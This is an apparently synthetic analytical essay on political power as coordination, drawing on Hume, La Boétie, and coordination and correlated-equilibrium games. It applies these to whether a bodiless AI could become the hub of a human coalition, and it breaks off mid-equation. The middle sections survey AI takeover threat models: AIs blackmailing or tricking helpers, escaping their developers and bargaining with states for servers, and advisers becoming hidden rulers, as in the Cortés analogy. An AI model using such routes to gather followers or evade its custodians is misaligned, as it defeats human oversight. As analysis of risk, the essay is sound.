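# Power as human cooperation, and whether an AI could become its hub

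## Why rulers who carry no weapons are obeyed

Political power is the ability to get other people to carry out one's decisions. In any state larger than a village, the ruler personally enforces almost nothing. Soldiers, tax collectors, judges and clerks do the enforcing, on orders from someone most of them have never met and any handful of them could overpower. Political theorists have puzzled since at least the sixteenth century over why millions of people obey one person far weaker than they are, sometimes losing their property and their lives by doing so.

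The usual answer is that a ruler's power consists of other people's cooperation, and that each person cooperates largely because he expects the rest to. This old answer is now also applied to *digital actors*, AI systems that act through messages, money, accounts and software, and have no armed force or robots of their own. If a human ruler's bodily strength contributes next to nothing to his power, an actor with no body might be able to hold the same position. Whether it could depends on what exactly sustains the human ruler's power.

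Here, *force* means the ability to physically compel someone by seizing, confining, injuring or killing him. A person has *authority* when others treat his orders as settling what they should do, whether they think he is entitled to give those orders or only expect everyone else to follow them.

### Hume on opinion

In *Of the First Principles of Government*, a short essay from the early 1740s, Hume argued that force is always on the side of the governed, who outnumber their governors, so the governors have "nothing to support them but opinion". This applies even to rulers with armies. Hume granted that a sultan of Egypt or an emperor of Rome might drive his unarmed subjects against their will, as one drives animals, but the sultan still had to lead his Mamluks (the slave soldiers of his army), and the emperor his praetorian guard, "like men, by their opinion". A ruler could hire a second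 guard to coerce the first, but the second guard would have to be willing too.

Hume used "opinion" to mean three beliefs. Opinion of interest is the belief that people benefit from having a government, and that the one they have is about as good as any other they could easily set up. Opinion of right to power is the belief that their ruler is entitled to rule. Hume thought this came mostly from how long the government had existed, since antiquity "always begets the opinion of right". Opinion of right to property is the belief that people are entitled to what they own.

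Hume argues that hope of reward, fear and affection are secondary reasons for obeying a ruler. A ruler can attract followers with posts and pensions only if they already expect him to be able to deliver them. The promise can strengthen an authority that exists, or that people at least hope for, but it cannot create one among the public at large. Affection is limited too, since a wise and virtuous person with no public role influences only a narrow circle. Fear is limited because a tyrant's own bodily force "can reach but a small way", and any further power he has rests "either on our own opinion, or on the presumed opinion of others".

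Hume's last phrase allows for a kingdom in which nobody believes in the king but everybody obeys him. A guard who despises the king will still obey an order to arrest someone if he expects the other guards to arrest him for refusing. The other guards may despise the king too and obey for the same reason. Their expectations about each other are correct because they all obey.

Hume applied the same reasoning to heavy weapons. In "Of the Original Contract", another of his *Essays, Moral, Political and Literary*, he called the force of fleets and armies "plainly political, and derived from authority". A ruler can use a navy's guns because the admirals and crews take his orders.

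Hume was more doubtful about money. James Harrington had argued in *Oceana* (1656) that political power follows property, above all land. In *Essays, Moral, Political, and Literary*, Hume argued that this goes too far. A class of men could own a large share of a country for ages without governing it if the constitution gave them no part in government, because they would have no pretext for giving orders. If they had even a small constitutional share, they could gradually extend it until their power matched their property, which is how Hume thought the House of Commons had grown. On this account, wealth enlarges authority that its owners already have, which is directly relevant to a digital actor with a great deal of money and no office.

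Sagar, in *The State Without Sovereignty*, contrasts this way of thinking with that of Thomas Hobbes. For Hobbes, the consent of the ruled gives the sovereign both supreme power and a legitimate right to use it, even if a conqueror extracts that consent at sword point. His theory runs into trouble when power and right no longer go together. If rebels win and the old sovereign can no longer protect anyone, it becomes unclear whom the subjects should obey. Hume instead asked how the ruled come to believe they are obliged to obey superiors whom they always outnumber. A ruler with a title but no weapons is therefore a hard case for Hobbes, while Hume treats it as a question of fact about whether people still take him for the ruler.

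### La Boétie's chain

Étienne de La Boétie, a French judge, had raised the same puzzle more angrily almost two centuries earlier. In *The Discourse of Voluntary Servitude*, which he wrote as a student around 1552 and never published, he asked how whole nations come to suffer under one man who has only the power they give him. He argued that a tyrant has two eyes and two hands like anybody else, and can spy on a whole country only because its inhabitants lend him their eyes.

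Most people obey out of custom. The first generation submits to force, but those born later have known nothing else and do willingly what their parents were forced to do. Rulers reinforce custom with entertainment. According to La Boétie, Cyrus of Persia answered a revolt in the Lydian capital by opening taverns, brothels and public games there, which kept the Lydians under control so well that he never had to use force against them again.

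Custom does not explain the people who do the ruler's work, and for them La Boétie had a separate account, which he called the secret of domination. He thought guards and halberds were mostly for show, and observed that more Roman emperors had died at the hands of their own archers than had escaped danger with their help. Five or six people keep the tyrant in place. They have his ear and share his plunder. Under these six are six hundred who profit from them, and the six hundred maintain six thousand, to whom they give provinces to govern and finances to manage. Beyond the six thousand, hundreds of thousands and finally millions hang on the same cord by some profit, large or small. The tyrant need only deal with the six. Even their reward costs him nothing, since he takes it from the country first; the Romans who cheered for a free bushel of wheat, La Boétie remarked, were getting back a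 part of their own property. (Selectorate theory, a modern account of how leaders survive, gives the people whom a ruler cannot do without the name of winning coalition.)

La Boétie concluded that because a tyrant has only what people give him, they can bring him down without attacking him if they stop giving it. He compared the tyrant to a colossus that falls when its pedestal is taken away. He went so far as to say that people need only wish for freedom to have it.

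A tyrant falls if everyone stops obeying him at once, but if one man stops alone, he goes to prison and the tyrant stays in power. According to the Independent Institute, an American think tank, protesters in the salt-tax revolt of La Boétie's youth killed the tax's director general and two of his officers, and the authorities responded by killing 140 commoners, whipping many others and imposing exorbitant fines. La Boétie came close to identifying the difficulty of acting together when he wrote that, under the Turkish sultan, the lovers of liberty achieve nothing, however many there are, because they are "not known to one another". He also recalled the complaint of Momus, the god of mockery, that humans were made without a little window in the heart to show their thoughts.

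### Ten officers

In a simple game that illustrates the difficulty, a ruler needs at least six of his ten officers to carry out his orders. Each officer decides whether to obey without knowing what the others will do. If six or more obey, the regime survives, the officers who obeyed keep their pay and rank, and those who refused are punished. If fewer than six obey, the regime falls and the officers who obeyed are on the losing side.

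| | Six or more obey | Fewer than six obey |
|---|---|---|
| An officer who obeys gets | 2 | −3 |
| An officer who refuses gets | −5 | 3 |

If all ten officers obey, the regime will stand even if one of them refuses, and refusing would lower his payoff from 2 to −5, so each keeps obeying. If all ten refuse, the regime will fall even if one of them goes back to obeying, and obeying would lower his payoff from 3 to −3, so each keeps refusing. Both outcomes are Nash equilibria, meaning that no officer gains by changing his own choice alone.

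No other split of the ten is stable. When seven, eight or nine obey, the refusers would do better to join them. When exactly six obey, any one of them could bring the regime down by refusing, and get 3 instead of 2. When one to five obey, they would do better to refuse.

All ten officers want the regime gone, since each gets 3 if all refuse and 2 if all obey. It can still last indefinitely, because at least five of them must refuse together to bring it down. If only four refuse, the regime survives and each of the four gets −5.

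None of the payoffs in the table depends on the ruler's own strength, so he could be eighty years old and bedridden. The 2 is paid from revenue that obedient officers collect, and the −5 is the penalty they inflict on a disobedient one. This arrangement is called third-party punishment because followers carry out the penalty rather than the ruler. Each officer's choice depends on how likely he thinks the other nine are to obey. If he thinks that each of them will obey with the same probability, independently of the rest, obeying is his better choice once that probability passes about 55 percent.

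The numbers are invented, and the game makes two substantial assumptions, that somebody will notice who refused and that somebody will bother to punish him. Given those assumptions, the result does not depend on the particular numbers, as long as an officer does better on the winning side, whichever side wins.

This is a *coordination game*, a situation in which each person's best choice depends on what he expects the others to choose. It differs from the free-rider problem that usually comes up in discussions of revolt. In the typical case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem*, one person's payment cannot make an inadequate supply of a shared good adequate, and he can enjoy an adequate supply without paying, so he keeps his money whatever the others do. An officer wants to join his colleagues in refusing once he is sure they will refuse, rather than leave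 the risk to them. Real revolts probably contain some of both problems, since the people who move first tend to suffer the most.

Ten intelligent officers will not necessarily settle on the outcome they all like better. Some economists have proposed that a theory should never predict an equilibrium when another one is better for everybody. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, rejects this rule with an example that has the same structure as the officers' problem. Two people meet, and each is friendly or aggressive. If both are friendly they get 50 each, if both are aggressive they get 20 each, and a friendly person who meets an aggressive one gets nothing. Myerson imagines two islands with the same resources and equally rational inhabitants, who expect friendliness on one and aggression on the other. Someone who is friendly on the second island gets 0 instead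 of 20, and his example does not change what the others expect. In Myerson's view, such expectations change only when someone whom people already regard as a leader directs them all to the better equilibrium at once.

### Common knowledge and focal points

Many people may privately resent a ruler without expecting one another to refuse his orders. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) opens with a class in which every student knows that the instructor will be late, but each may think that only she knows. Then one student says aloud that the instructor told her he would be late. The others already knew this, but now each also knows that the rest know, that the rest know she knows, and so on without end. Knowledge of this kind is called *common knowledge*.

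Publicly stating what everyone can already see can change what people do, as a puzzle from the same entry shows. Two people at a picnic have sauce on their faces, and each can see the other's face but not her own. The cook announces that at least one person at the table is messy, which everyone can already see, and says he will keep ringing a bell until the messy ones have wiped their faces. Nobody moves at the first ring. Each of the two then reasons that if the other had seen only clean faces, she would have known that she was the messy one and wiped her face. Since the other didn't, each concludes that her own face must be messy too, and both wipe their faces at the second ring. Neither could have worked this out without the announcement, although it told them only what they could already see. For the same reason, a ruler whose ten officers each hate him in private has a good deal to fear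 from one meeting at which they say so.

Common knowledge of discontent is still not enough. Even if all ten officers knew the whole payoff table, and knew that the others knew it, both outcomes would remain stable. They also need a reason to expect the others to refuse at a particular time. A *focal point*, which the economist Thomas Schelling described in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), can supply that reason. It is an option that people settle on because each expects the others to settle on it. Schelling asked his students where and when they would go to meet a stranger in New York if the two could not communicate beforehand. According to the American Economic Association, many chose the clock in Grand Central Station at noon. The place needs no other merit if it stands out and each person expects it to stand out to the other.

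On Myerson's account, leaders are one instance of a general kind of focal point. In another of his games, two people each decide whether to claim an asset worth, say, 99. If both claim it, they fight and lose 1 each, and if both defer, neither gets it. With no understanding about whose it is, each claims 99 times in 100, and they fight so often that on average neither gains anything. If an arbitrator whom both recognise names one of them as the owner, the named person does best to claim and the other to defer, although the arbitrator cannot force either of them. The other person gives way because the owner has also heard the ruling and will act on it. Myerson explains high office in the same way, since people want to recognise the official whom everyone else recognises. Basu's *The republic of beliefs* similarly ties law to beliefs and expectations, against the background of a common complaint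 from developing economies that the law looks good on paper but nobody implements it.

A *hub* is an actor whose signals people act on because each expects the others to do the same. A supporter *defects* when he stops obeying, whether by leaving, refusing, informing or joining a rival.

The same logic also limits this position. An arbitrator can't settle a dispute if the loser can appeal to someone higher, so people have to agree on who has jurisdiction and when a ruling is final. A hub's instructions also have to form an equilibrium, meaning that no one can gain by disobeying while everyone else complies. Otherwise, those who would gain will disobey even if they recognize the leader, and the plan will fail.

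### The question about a digital actor

The definition of a hub does not require a body. Myerson extends the idea even to oracles. If people share a belief that some unpredictable process speaks for the divine order, and that nobody may ask it the same question twice, its rulings can be self-enforcing without any further act by the god. Similarly, replacing the ruler in the ten-officer game with a digital actor would leave every number in the table unchanged.

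An officer does well by obeying only if he expects the others to obey, and a payoff table cannot show whether people would come to expect this of one another when the orders come from a machine. The table also leaves out *custodians*, the people who physically or legally control the computers, accounts and keys that a digital actor depends on. The question is whether an actor with money, accounts and communications, but no soldiers or robots, could be the hub of a group of human supporters, or whether supporters it cannot physically coerce would abandon it. Dividing this question by task helps, because success at one task is weak evidence of success at the next.

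In this game, a newcomer has a harder task than an incumbent because he must create the expectation that he will be obeyed. When all ten officers refuse, one who starts to obey alone gets −3. Six would have to start together, and each would then get 2 instead of the 3 he had before. A newcomer must therefore offer supporters something better than those payoffs or take over a position that people already recognise. Hume's remarks on reward and property support this, since promises and wealth work best for someone whom people already expect to be in charge.

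A government has to turn obedience into results, which an oracle need not do. It must issue instructions that no one would gain by being the only one to break, and find out whether people followed them, all through subordinates who have their own aims. La Boétie thought tyrants often failed at this. He describes six favourites who manage a tyrant so well that people blame him for their crimes as well as his own.

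To keep being obeyed, a ruler must keep supporters even when they have a better offer or a rival gives them something else to coordinate on. Ten officers who each obey because they expect the others to obey can all stop together if that expectation changes. Visible refusals can spread in a cascade because each one makes the next less dangerous. Human rulers with guards have often lost their supporters' obedience, and most of the killers in La Boétie's list of murdered emperors were the people closest to the throne.

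## The case that an AI could become the centre of a human coalition

Most people who think an AI could gather a human following reached the idea by answering the objection that a program with no hands, running on somebody else's computers, seems unable to do much to anyone. They reply that it could get people to act for it, as human leaders do, and that a very capable AI could do this at least as well as the most successful human leaders have.

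Scott Alexander, an American psychiatrist and blogger, gave a plain version of this reply in his *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016). A superintelligence is a mind much more intelligent than any human's. Alexander saw no reason to expect one to be brilliant at technology but bad with people, as is often imagined, because persuasion is a skill too, though a different one from proving theorems. He argued that Hitler won control of a continent because he spoke well and knew what his listeners hated, and that a superintelligence, being far more skilled, could achieve at least as much by talking.

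Hitler's career supports part of this. His speeches won him followers before he had any power to compel them, and those followers fought for him in the streets and later in the army. But his success is a lower bound on what such skill can achieve only if his skill produced it. Many gifted agitators in the 1920s failed to gain power, and Hitler was also helped by a lost war, a depression and the conservative politicians who made him chancellor. An AI with twice his talent might also fail in a contented country.

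Alexander's second lower bound is Satoshi Nakamoto, the pseudonymous inventor of Bitcoin, who posted its design to a cryptography forum, kept a stock of the coins and became a multibillionaire when other people adopted the currency. This is closer to the case of a digital actor, because Nakamoto could not force anyone to use Bitcoin. People accept the coins because they expect others to accept them, much as the ten officers obey because they expect the others to obey. But the fortune did not make Nakamoto a ruler. He left the project within a few years, and people continued to coordinate on Bitcoin without him.

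### From hired hands to allies

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone. *How will AIs be able to affect us if they’re digital?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book, addresses how an AI without hands could act in the world. They argue that an AI that can talk to users or reach the internet can get people to help by paying, blackmailing, tricking or simply asking them. They compare it to crime bosses who ran their empires from prison, and add that it could do anything a remote worker or a hacker does from a desk.

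All of this would get an AI helpers but not a following, so it would not make the AI a hub. A courier paid to deliver a package need not know who sent it, and he doesn't care whether anyone else obeys the sender. Someone who is helping because he was tricked will stop when he finds out, and a blackmail victim looks for a way out from the start. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument doesn't require a following, since they think a superintelligence might need only a couple of assistants with access to a biology laboratory. An AI that governed through people would need many more.

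Superhuman intelligence may not be necessary either. Training an AI model takes far more computation than running it. Suppose that training took 10<sup>30</sup> operations and that each running copy used 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second. The same amount of computation could then run about 300 million copies for a year. If each copy could do what a competent person can do online, together they would resemble a large nation of skilled workers who could write to anyone and earn money but never meet anyone in person. They could pay people to rent property and servers for them, and promise early supporters good treatment if they ended up in charge.

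The figures are only assumptions, but even with better figures, the people who rented the servers would become custodians of whatever ran on them. An AI that recruited allies to escape its old custodians would therefore have new ones, who could also switch it off.

In *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)* (2023), Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the risks of advanced AI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel how an AI that had escaped its developers might bargain with governments. Countries that had fallen behind in AI and distrusted the countries in the lead might give up a lot to catch up. The AI could offer North Korea, Russia or China advanced technology in return for server farms, workers and protection. The government would have trouble trusting the AI, but it could check some of the benefits immediately. It would also have to consider that if it refused, another government might take the deal.

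Patel doubted that any government would be stupid enough to accept the AI's offer. Shulman replied that the AI could argue, for instance, that it never elected the officials it was supposed to obey, and that treating its partners well afterwards would require little from it. His point about competition seems stronger. A lagging state that accepts gets ahead of the other governments if they refuse, and avoids falling further behind if they accept. Accepting therefore looks better either way, provided the government believes that the AI will deliver and that the arrangement won't end in its own overthrow. Both are a lot to assume, and a government that doubted either would have good reason to report the offer to its rivals.

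Shulman also thought that an AI would need fewer allies if it could make each of them stronger. He recalled that in the initial fighting of the two American wars against Iraq, Iraqi losses were about a hundred times American losses, largely because American weapons hit their targets. An AI that improved its allies' targeting and intelligence might give a small faction a similar advantage. He put less weight on persuasion than Alexander did, and told Patel that people resist it a good deal and that no such tool is a "magic weapon". His AI also makes threats and eventually commands robots, so it is better equipped than a digital actor, which would have to rely on bargaining alone.

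### Cortés and his allies

Shulman cited the Spanish conquest of Mexico as evidence that a small outside power can assemble such a coalition. The conquistadors became a Schelling point, or focal point, for groups that already disliked Aztec rule, and most of the people who overthrew the Aztecs were locals. He thought "human factions trying to navigate things for themselves" could similarly do much of the work of subjugating humanity.

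Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) had developed the comparison in an essay for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. In his account, Hernán Cortés landed in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, intending to conquer an empire of several million people. He destroyed his ships so that his men could not retreat. As he marched inland, he lost Spaniards but gained local allies who resented the Aztecs. In Tenochtitlán, an island capital of more than 200,000 people, he took the emperor hostage in his own palace and ruled through him for a time.

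Then a second Spanish force, twice the size of Cortés's, arrived on the coast to arrest him because his expedition was illegal. Cortés left 200 men to guard the emperor, surprised and beat the newcomers, and added the survivors to his army. By July 1520 the capital was in revolt. His men killed the emperor and fought their way out at night with heavy losses. They found shelter in Tlaxcala, a city that had been thinking of rebelling, and from there Cortés and the Tlaxcalans launched a general uprising. Smallpox was killing people on every side. Many cities stayed loyal to the Aztecs, some tried to remain neutral, and some joined Cortés and later deserted him.

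At the final assault, in May 1521, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors. Spaniards made up roughly 0.5 to 1.2 percent of the army that took Tenochtitlán. The Spanish later broke their treaties with these allies and took control of the whole region.

Kokotajlo warned that he was no historian, but later added that he had read three long histories and stood by his original claims. He rejected the story that the locals followed the Spaniards as gods, as he said most modern historians do. He also doubted that weapons were enough to explain the outcome, because he did not think 500 local warriors would have taken over Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them well and gone home. He guessed that the missing factor was skill in strategy and diplomacy, which the Spaniards had gained in earlier conquests.

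Shulman's reading suggests that Cortés also benefited from being an outsider. If the five hundred well-armed men had come from one Mexican city, its neighbours might have preferred the Aztecs to a local rival. Cortés had no part in the local quarrels, so cities that would never have followed each other could follow him. An AI might appeal in the same way to human factions that don't trust one another, unless they saw it as belonging to the company or country that built it.

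The obvious objection is that Cortés and his men were physically there, with armour, horses and cannons. How much this matters depends on the stage of the conquest, and it matters a great deal at the start. Cortés took control of the Aztec government by seizing its ruler. Francisco Pizarro did the same in Peru in 1532, when his 168 soldiers ambushed the Inca emperor, killed his retinue and gave orders through their captive. A digital actor cannot kidnap anyone, so Peru and the first year in Mexico are poor evidence of what it could do.

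The analogy fits the alliance of 1521 better. A thousand Spaniards could not have forced 80,000 or more warriors to besiege a city, and the defections that Kokotajlo mentions suggest that allies could leave. Presumably most stayed because they wanted the Aztecs beaten and thought enough others would stay too. Spanish arms helped create that expectation, because the allies had seen them win battles. A digital actor would need to bring something else that visibly improved its side's chances, such as money, stolen plans or the better targeting that Shulman described.

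An AI would also find it harder to show that it was committed. Cortés had destroyed his ships and was likely to die with everyone else if the siege failed. Supporters of an AI that can keep copies of itself elsewhere would know that it could lose the war and survive.

The last stage of the conquest is the hardest to apply to an AI, because the Spaniards subdued their former allies with soldiers, some of them reinforcements from overseas. Kokotajlo's version of an AI takeover avoids this difficulty because people do the fighting. He imagined a war between humans and "humans-with-AI-advisers" in which the second side wins and the advisers turn out to be the real rulers, using the people who obey them to put down the people who don't. This kind of third-party punishment is possible in principle, but the conquest of Mexico is not an example of it, because the Spaniards at the hub always had their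 own troops.

### A mediator that cannot punish

In some situations, game theory can show exactly whether armed people would follow the advice of someone who can neither hurt nor protect them. The payoffs below come from Aumann (1987), *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*. To illustrate them, suppose two allied commanders have captured a town, and each decides whether to press his claim to it or yield. The first commander's payoff comes first in each pair.

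| | Second yields | Second presses |
|---|---|---|
| First yields | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| First presses | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

If both yield, they share the town. If only one presses, he gets most of it. If both press, they fight and get nothing. Game theorists call this Chicken.

The game has two equilibria in which one commander presses and the other yields, but it gives them no way to tell who should do which. In a third equilibrium, each yields at random with probability 2/3. If the second commander does this, the first averages 6 × 2/3 + 2 × 1/3 = 4.67 from yielding and 7 × 2/3 = 4.67 from pressing, so he cannot do better by changing his behaviour. Each commander averages 4.67, and they fight one time in nine.

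A mediator now picks one of three outcomes with equal chances (both commanders yield, only the first presses, or only the second presses) and privately tells each commander what he should do. Both commanders know the odds, but neither hears what the other was told.

If the mediator tells the first commander to press, he knows it told the second to yield. He gets 7 by obeying and 6 by yielding, so he obeys. If it tells him to yield, it is equally likely to have told the second to yield or to press. He gets (6 + 2)/2 = 4 on average by obeying and (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5 by disobeying, so he obeys. The same holds for the second commander. They never fight, and each gets (6 + 7 + 2)/3 = 5 on average.

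Aumann called this a *correlated equilibrium*, a way of drawing recommendations such that nobody gains by departing from their own recommendation as long as the others follow theirs. The mediator never punishes anyone. Commanders are deterred from pressing out of turn by the even chance that the other commander is pressing too.

The mediator has to keep its messages private. If the first commander learned that both of them had been told to yield, he would press and take 7 instead of 6. A public coin toss to decide who presses would also prevent fights, but each would get only (7 + 2)/2 = 4.5 on average, less than they get without any help in the third equilibrium.

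A mediator in this position has power even without weapons, because it can choose among several arrangements that people will obey. It could give the town to the first commander by telling him to press every time and the second always to yield. The second would obey even though he would get only 2, because pressing would get him 0.

A digital actor could not make people act against their own interest just by telling them what to do, though. Aumann's paper also contains a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which two people get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if neither does. If only one cooperates, he gets 0 and the other gets 6. If a coin toss decided who got the 6, and both obeyed, they would average 3 each. But the one told to cooperate would get 0 by obeying and 1 by refusing, so he refuses. Many things that governments want, such as taxes and service at the front, also require people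 to act against their own interest. A digital actor could obtain them only if somebody rewarded those who complied or penalised those who did not.

Experiments suggest that people follow such a mediator fairly often when its advice is good for them. Duffy and Feltovich (2008) had people play Chicken with private recommendations drawn from known odds. Following the "good" recommendations gave players more than any even-handed mixture of the ordinary equilibria. Following the "bad" ones gave them less than any ordinary equilibrium, although obeying was still each player's best choice if the other obeyed. *'Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies'* (Forges and Ray, 2024) reports that players followed about 75 percent of the good recommendations and 53 percent of the bad ones. A player who tossed a coin instead would match the advice half the time, so the bad advice had little visible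 effect.

This is a problem for a hub that means to exploit its followers. Players seem to have doubted that others would follow bad recommendations, or to have disliked the recommendations themselves, even though in theory these were just as self-enforcing as the good ones. Forges and Ray caution that it is hard to separate the possible reasons for such behaviour. *Following Recommendations from Public and Private Correlation Devices* (Bone, Drouvelis and colleagues, 2024) compared public and private recommendations with the same expected payoffs and still found that players obeyed them at significantly different rates. Players also knew the odds behind the mediator's advice from the start, which gave it credibility that a digital actor would have to earn.

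### Why usefulness does not secure the position

The commanders gain from having a mediator, but the calculation does not depend on who the mediator is. A clerk could prepare three pairs of sealed envelopes, shuffle the pairs and hand each commander one envelope from the same pair. As Forges and Ray explain, the theory does not require a mediator at all. A correlated equilibrium needs only some outside event about which the players have suitably linked information, and in some games the players can get the same effect by talking to each other directly.

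A mediator that everyone already uses has some protection against rivals, because anyone who switches alone does worse. If the first commander starts taking advice from a new mediator with the same odds while the second stays with the old one, their recommendations are no longer coordinated. The second still yields two times in three, but independently of what the first does, so the first gets 4.67 on average instead of 5. Neither would lose anything if both switched together.

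The same third of a point limits what the mediator can demand in return for its service. If the commanders would otherwise fall back on the third equilibrium, the service is worth 5 − 4.67 = 0.33 to each of them, and they would do better without it if it demanded more. If a rival offers the same service for less and the commanders can agree to switch together, the mediator can't demand even that much. So an AI that brought a coalition together could be consulted by everyone in it, yet nobody would be afraid to replace it. It would be harder to replace if it did the job much better than its rivals, or if its followers trusted no one else to do it.

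### What a digital actor might do better

Speed is one possible advantage. A human conspirator who wanted the ten officers to mutiny would usually have to approach them one by one, and each new recruit may inform on the rest before the plot is ready. An AI could write to all ten in the same minute. It would still have to wait for them to decide, and an officer who suddenly gets a message urging him to mutiny may well suspect a trap.

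An AI could also hold many conversations at once. La Boétie's tyrant worked through six favourites, but an AI might speak directly to all six thousand people below them and learn what each one wanted. It could also advise each of them privately, as Aumann's mediator does. But private messages are a poor way to create common knowledge, because someone reading one on his phone cannot see whether anyone else received it, whereas Hitler's listeners could see one another cheering. Followers would also know that the AI could tell each of them a different story, so they would have to trust it or find a way to compare what it had told them.

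Consistency would help people trust an AI hub. People can plan around an arbitrator who decides similar cases alike, and an AI need not get tired, lose its temper or favour relatives. This advantage assumes that the AI gives the same answer when people phrase the same question differently, and that its custodians have not altered it since the last ruling. Supporters would also need a way to tell its messages from forgeries, since otherwise a rival could give orders in its name.

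Finally, a digital actor does not age. Supporters of an old or sick ruler have to think about who comes next, and they have little reason to rely on his promise of a reward in thirty years. An AI could in principle still be there to keep such a promise, but only if its custodians keep it running that long and its supporters accept each new version as the actor that made the promise. Companies retire AI models much sooner. *How will AIs be able to affect us if they’re digital?* recounts that when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, one of its chatbot models, with a newer one, many users protested and demanded the old model back, which suggests that they did not regard its successor as the same thing.

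## The case that its supporters would defect

An AI that helped a human coalition coordinate could still lose its place to a cheaper rival. Some sceptics doubt that an AI would gain such a place at all. They point out that very intelligent people seldom hold much power, and they see little reason to expect more of very intelligent machines. If they are right, an AI would have trouble attracting supporters. That is a different question from whether it could keep them, which the sceptics have written much less about.

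### Intelligence and power

Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, pointed out that under a common definition of intelligence, the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains, Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. If intelligence instead means skill with abstract concepts, the most powerful people are not the most intelligent, and physicists do not run the world. In Patel's view, power comes mainly from "having the authority and trust to get lots of people to collaborate with you". Donald Trump is powerful because the American government gives him a lot of authority and hundreds of millions of people consider that government legitimate.

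Hume would have agreed with this account of power, but it doesn't rule out an AI that people trust and obey. Patel grants that AI can seek power and that a digital mind could have whatever skills and drives Trump has. He claims that AI systems are now getting smarter by training on valuable tasks such as coding, and that being good at such tasks has little to do with power. He expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else through ordinary commerce, with no single AI outthinking the world. A reader commented on the essay that intelligence could still matter a great deal, even if charisma and a taste for risk matter too, and asked whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president.

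Katja Grace of AI Impacts had made a fuller argument four years earlier in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). She compared Alice, a Stone Age genius who may struggle all day to get a pot of water, with Bob, an average American who can order drinks from across the oceans. Bob has more power because he lives among people who have accumulated knowledge for millennia and who coordinate through banks and the internet. An AI could read much of that knowledge. But Bob's power also depends on other people employing him, paying him and listening to him, and they may choose not to do so for an AI. An AI also doesn't gain power by working if its owners keep everything it earns.

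Grace also thought AI systems had a serious disadvantage as employees, because people cannot check what an AI's values are. Even a well-meaning AI is a gamble for an employer who cannot tell that it means well. She was writing about hiring, but people deciding whether to follow an AI would face the same problem with more at stake, since they may not be able to remove a bad ruler the way an employer can usually dismiss a bad worker.

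Parts of her essay support the opposite view. She guessed that AI systems would coordinate better than humans. She also imagined a future in which AIs own nothing and people treat them with suspicion, but might at any time willingly hand them power because they speak so movingly about being an oppressed minority. The main safeguard is that everyone understands what the AIs are after. This safeguard depends on common knowledge, because someone who distrusts an AI but thinks most other people have started to believe it may decide that it is safer to go along.

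In *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book for Understanding AI, the American journalist Timothy B. Lee observed that Enrico Fermi, Leo Szilard and Alan Turing helped the Allies win the Second World War but did not gain significant political power. Their work made Roosevelt, Churchill and Truman more powerful, because only governments could enrich the uranium and intercept the messages. Most of these scientists never tried to take charge of anything, so their careers are weak evidence about an actor that does. Szilard is stronger evidence than Lee's argument suggests, because he tried to influence how the bomb was used. In July 1945 he organised a petition of scientists against using it on Japan without first giving the country a chance to surrender, but the government went ahead anyway.

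Lee also argued that a rogue AI would start at a massive material disadvantage to governments and large companies, and that people could ask other AI models for help against it. Its supporters could also ask a competing model whether the rogue AI's promises were plausible, which would make them harder to fool.

Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, another review of the same book, distinguishes understanding from acting, using the example of Google Maps, which can predict how long a journey will take but cannot clear the traffic. The distinction is weaker when applied to a digital actor, which can send messages and spend money.

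None of these writers argues that people who had already joined an AI would leave it, and nobody seems to have worked out that argument in full. It has to draw on political theory, where two models of human rulers are especially useful. One is about how much a ruler must pay to keep his supporters, and the other is about when members of a ruling group turn on each other.

### Why supporters stay

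*Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) sets out the main model of what is now called selectorate theory. The *selectorate* is everyone with an institutional say in choosing the leader, and S is their number. W is the size of the winning coalition, the smallest number of supporters who can keep the leader in power. In a modern democracy, the selectorate is the electorate. In a one-party dictatorship, it may be the party's members, and the winning coalition may be a small group of powerful officials.

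The leader can reward supporters with private goods, such as bribes and monopolies, which only they receive, or with public goods, such as national defence and the rule of law, which benefit everybody. In an example from the paper, a leader has $1,000, which would buy a public good worth $20 to each person in the country. If he needs ten supporters, he can give them $100 each, and they prefer the cash. If he needs a hundred, he can give them only $10 each, and they prefer the public good.

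*Building blocks of politics*, an online overview of the theory, illustrates this with Leopold II, king of the Belgians from 1865, who also ruled the Congo. Belgium under Leopold adopted universal male suffrage, restricted child labour and built railways. In the Congo, his mercenaries forced people to harvest rubber, and millions died. The overview attributes the contrast to the two countries' institutions, since the same man ruled both.

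People join a ruler for private goods, but a challenger can offer these too. He may even offer more, since he can promise to spend the whole budget on the people who bring him to power. In the model, supporters usually refuse because they don't know whether he will keep them afterwards. Every ruler gets on better with some people than with others, for reasons such as friendship or ideology, and nobody knows whom the challenger will favour until he takes office. He will then replace the supporters who suit him less. A defector's chance of keeping a place is W/S, the number of places divided by the number of people who could fill them.

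A small W/S therefore makes supporters loyal. Under the tsars, only aristocrats could hold senior office in Russia, so a tsar had a limited choice of replacements for a minister. Stalin could appoint almost anyone, including Nikita Khrushchev, who came from a peasant family. Stalin's subordinates knew that he or his successor could easily replace them.

### What loyalty costs

A simplified case shows how strong this effect can be. A ruler has 1,000 a year to spend, needs ten supporters, and rewards them only with private goods. Supporters have a discount factor of 0.9, so they value a payment next year at 90 percent of the same payment today, a payment in two years at 81 percent, and so on. A payment of *g* every year, starting now, is worth *g*/(1 − 0.9) = 10*g* to them.

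A challenger with the same budget offers each of them 100 in his first year. After that he will pay only the going rate *g*, and only to the people he keeps. Those later payments would be worth 9*g* to someone who was sure of them, so a defector expects 100 + 9 × (W/S) × *g*. The incumbent has to pay enough to match this:

10*g* = 100 + 9 × (W/S) × *g*

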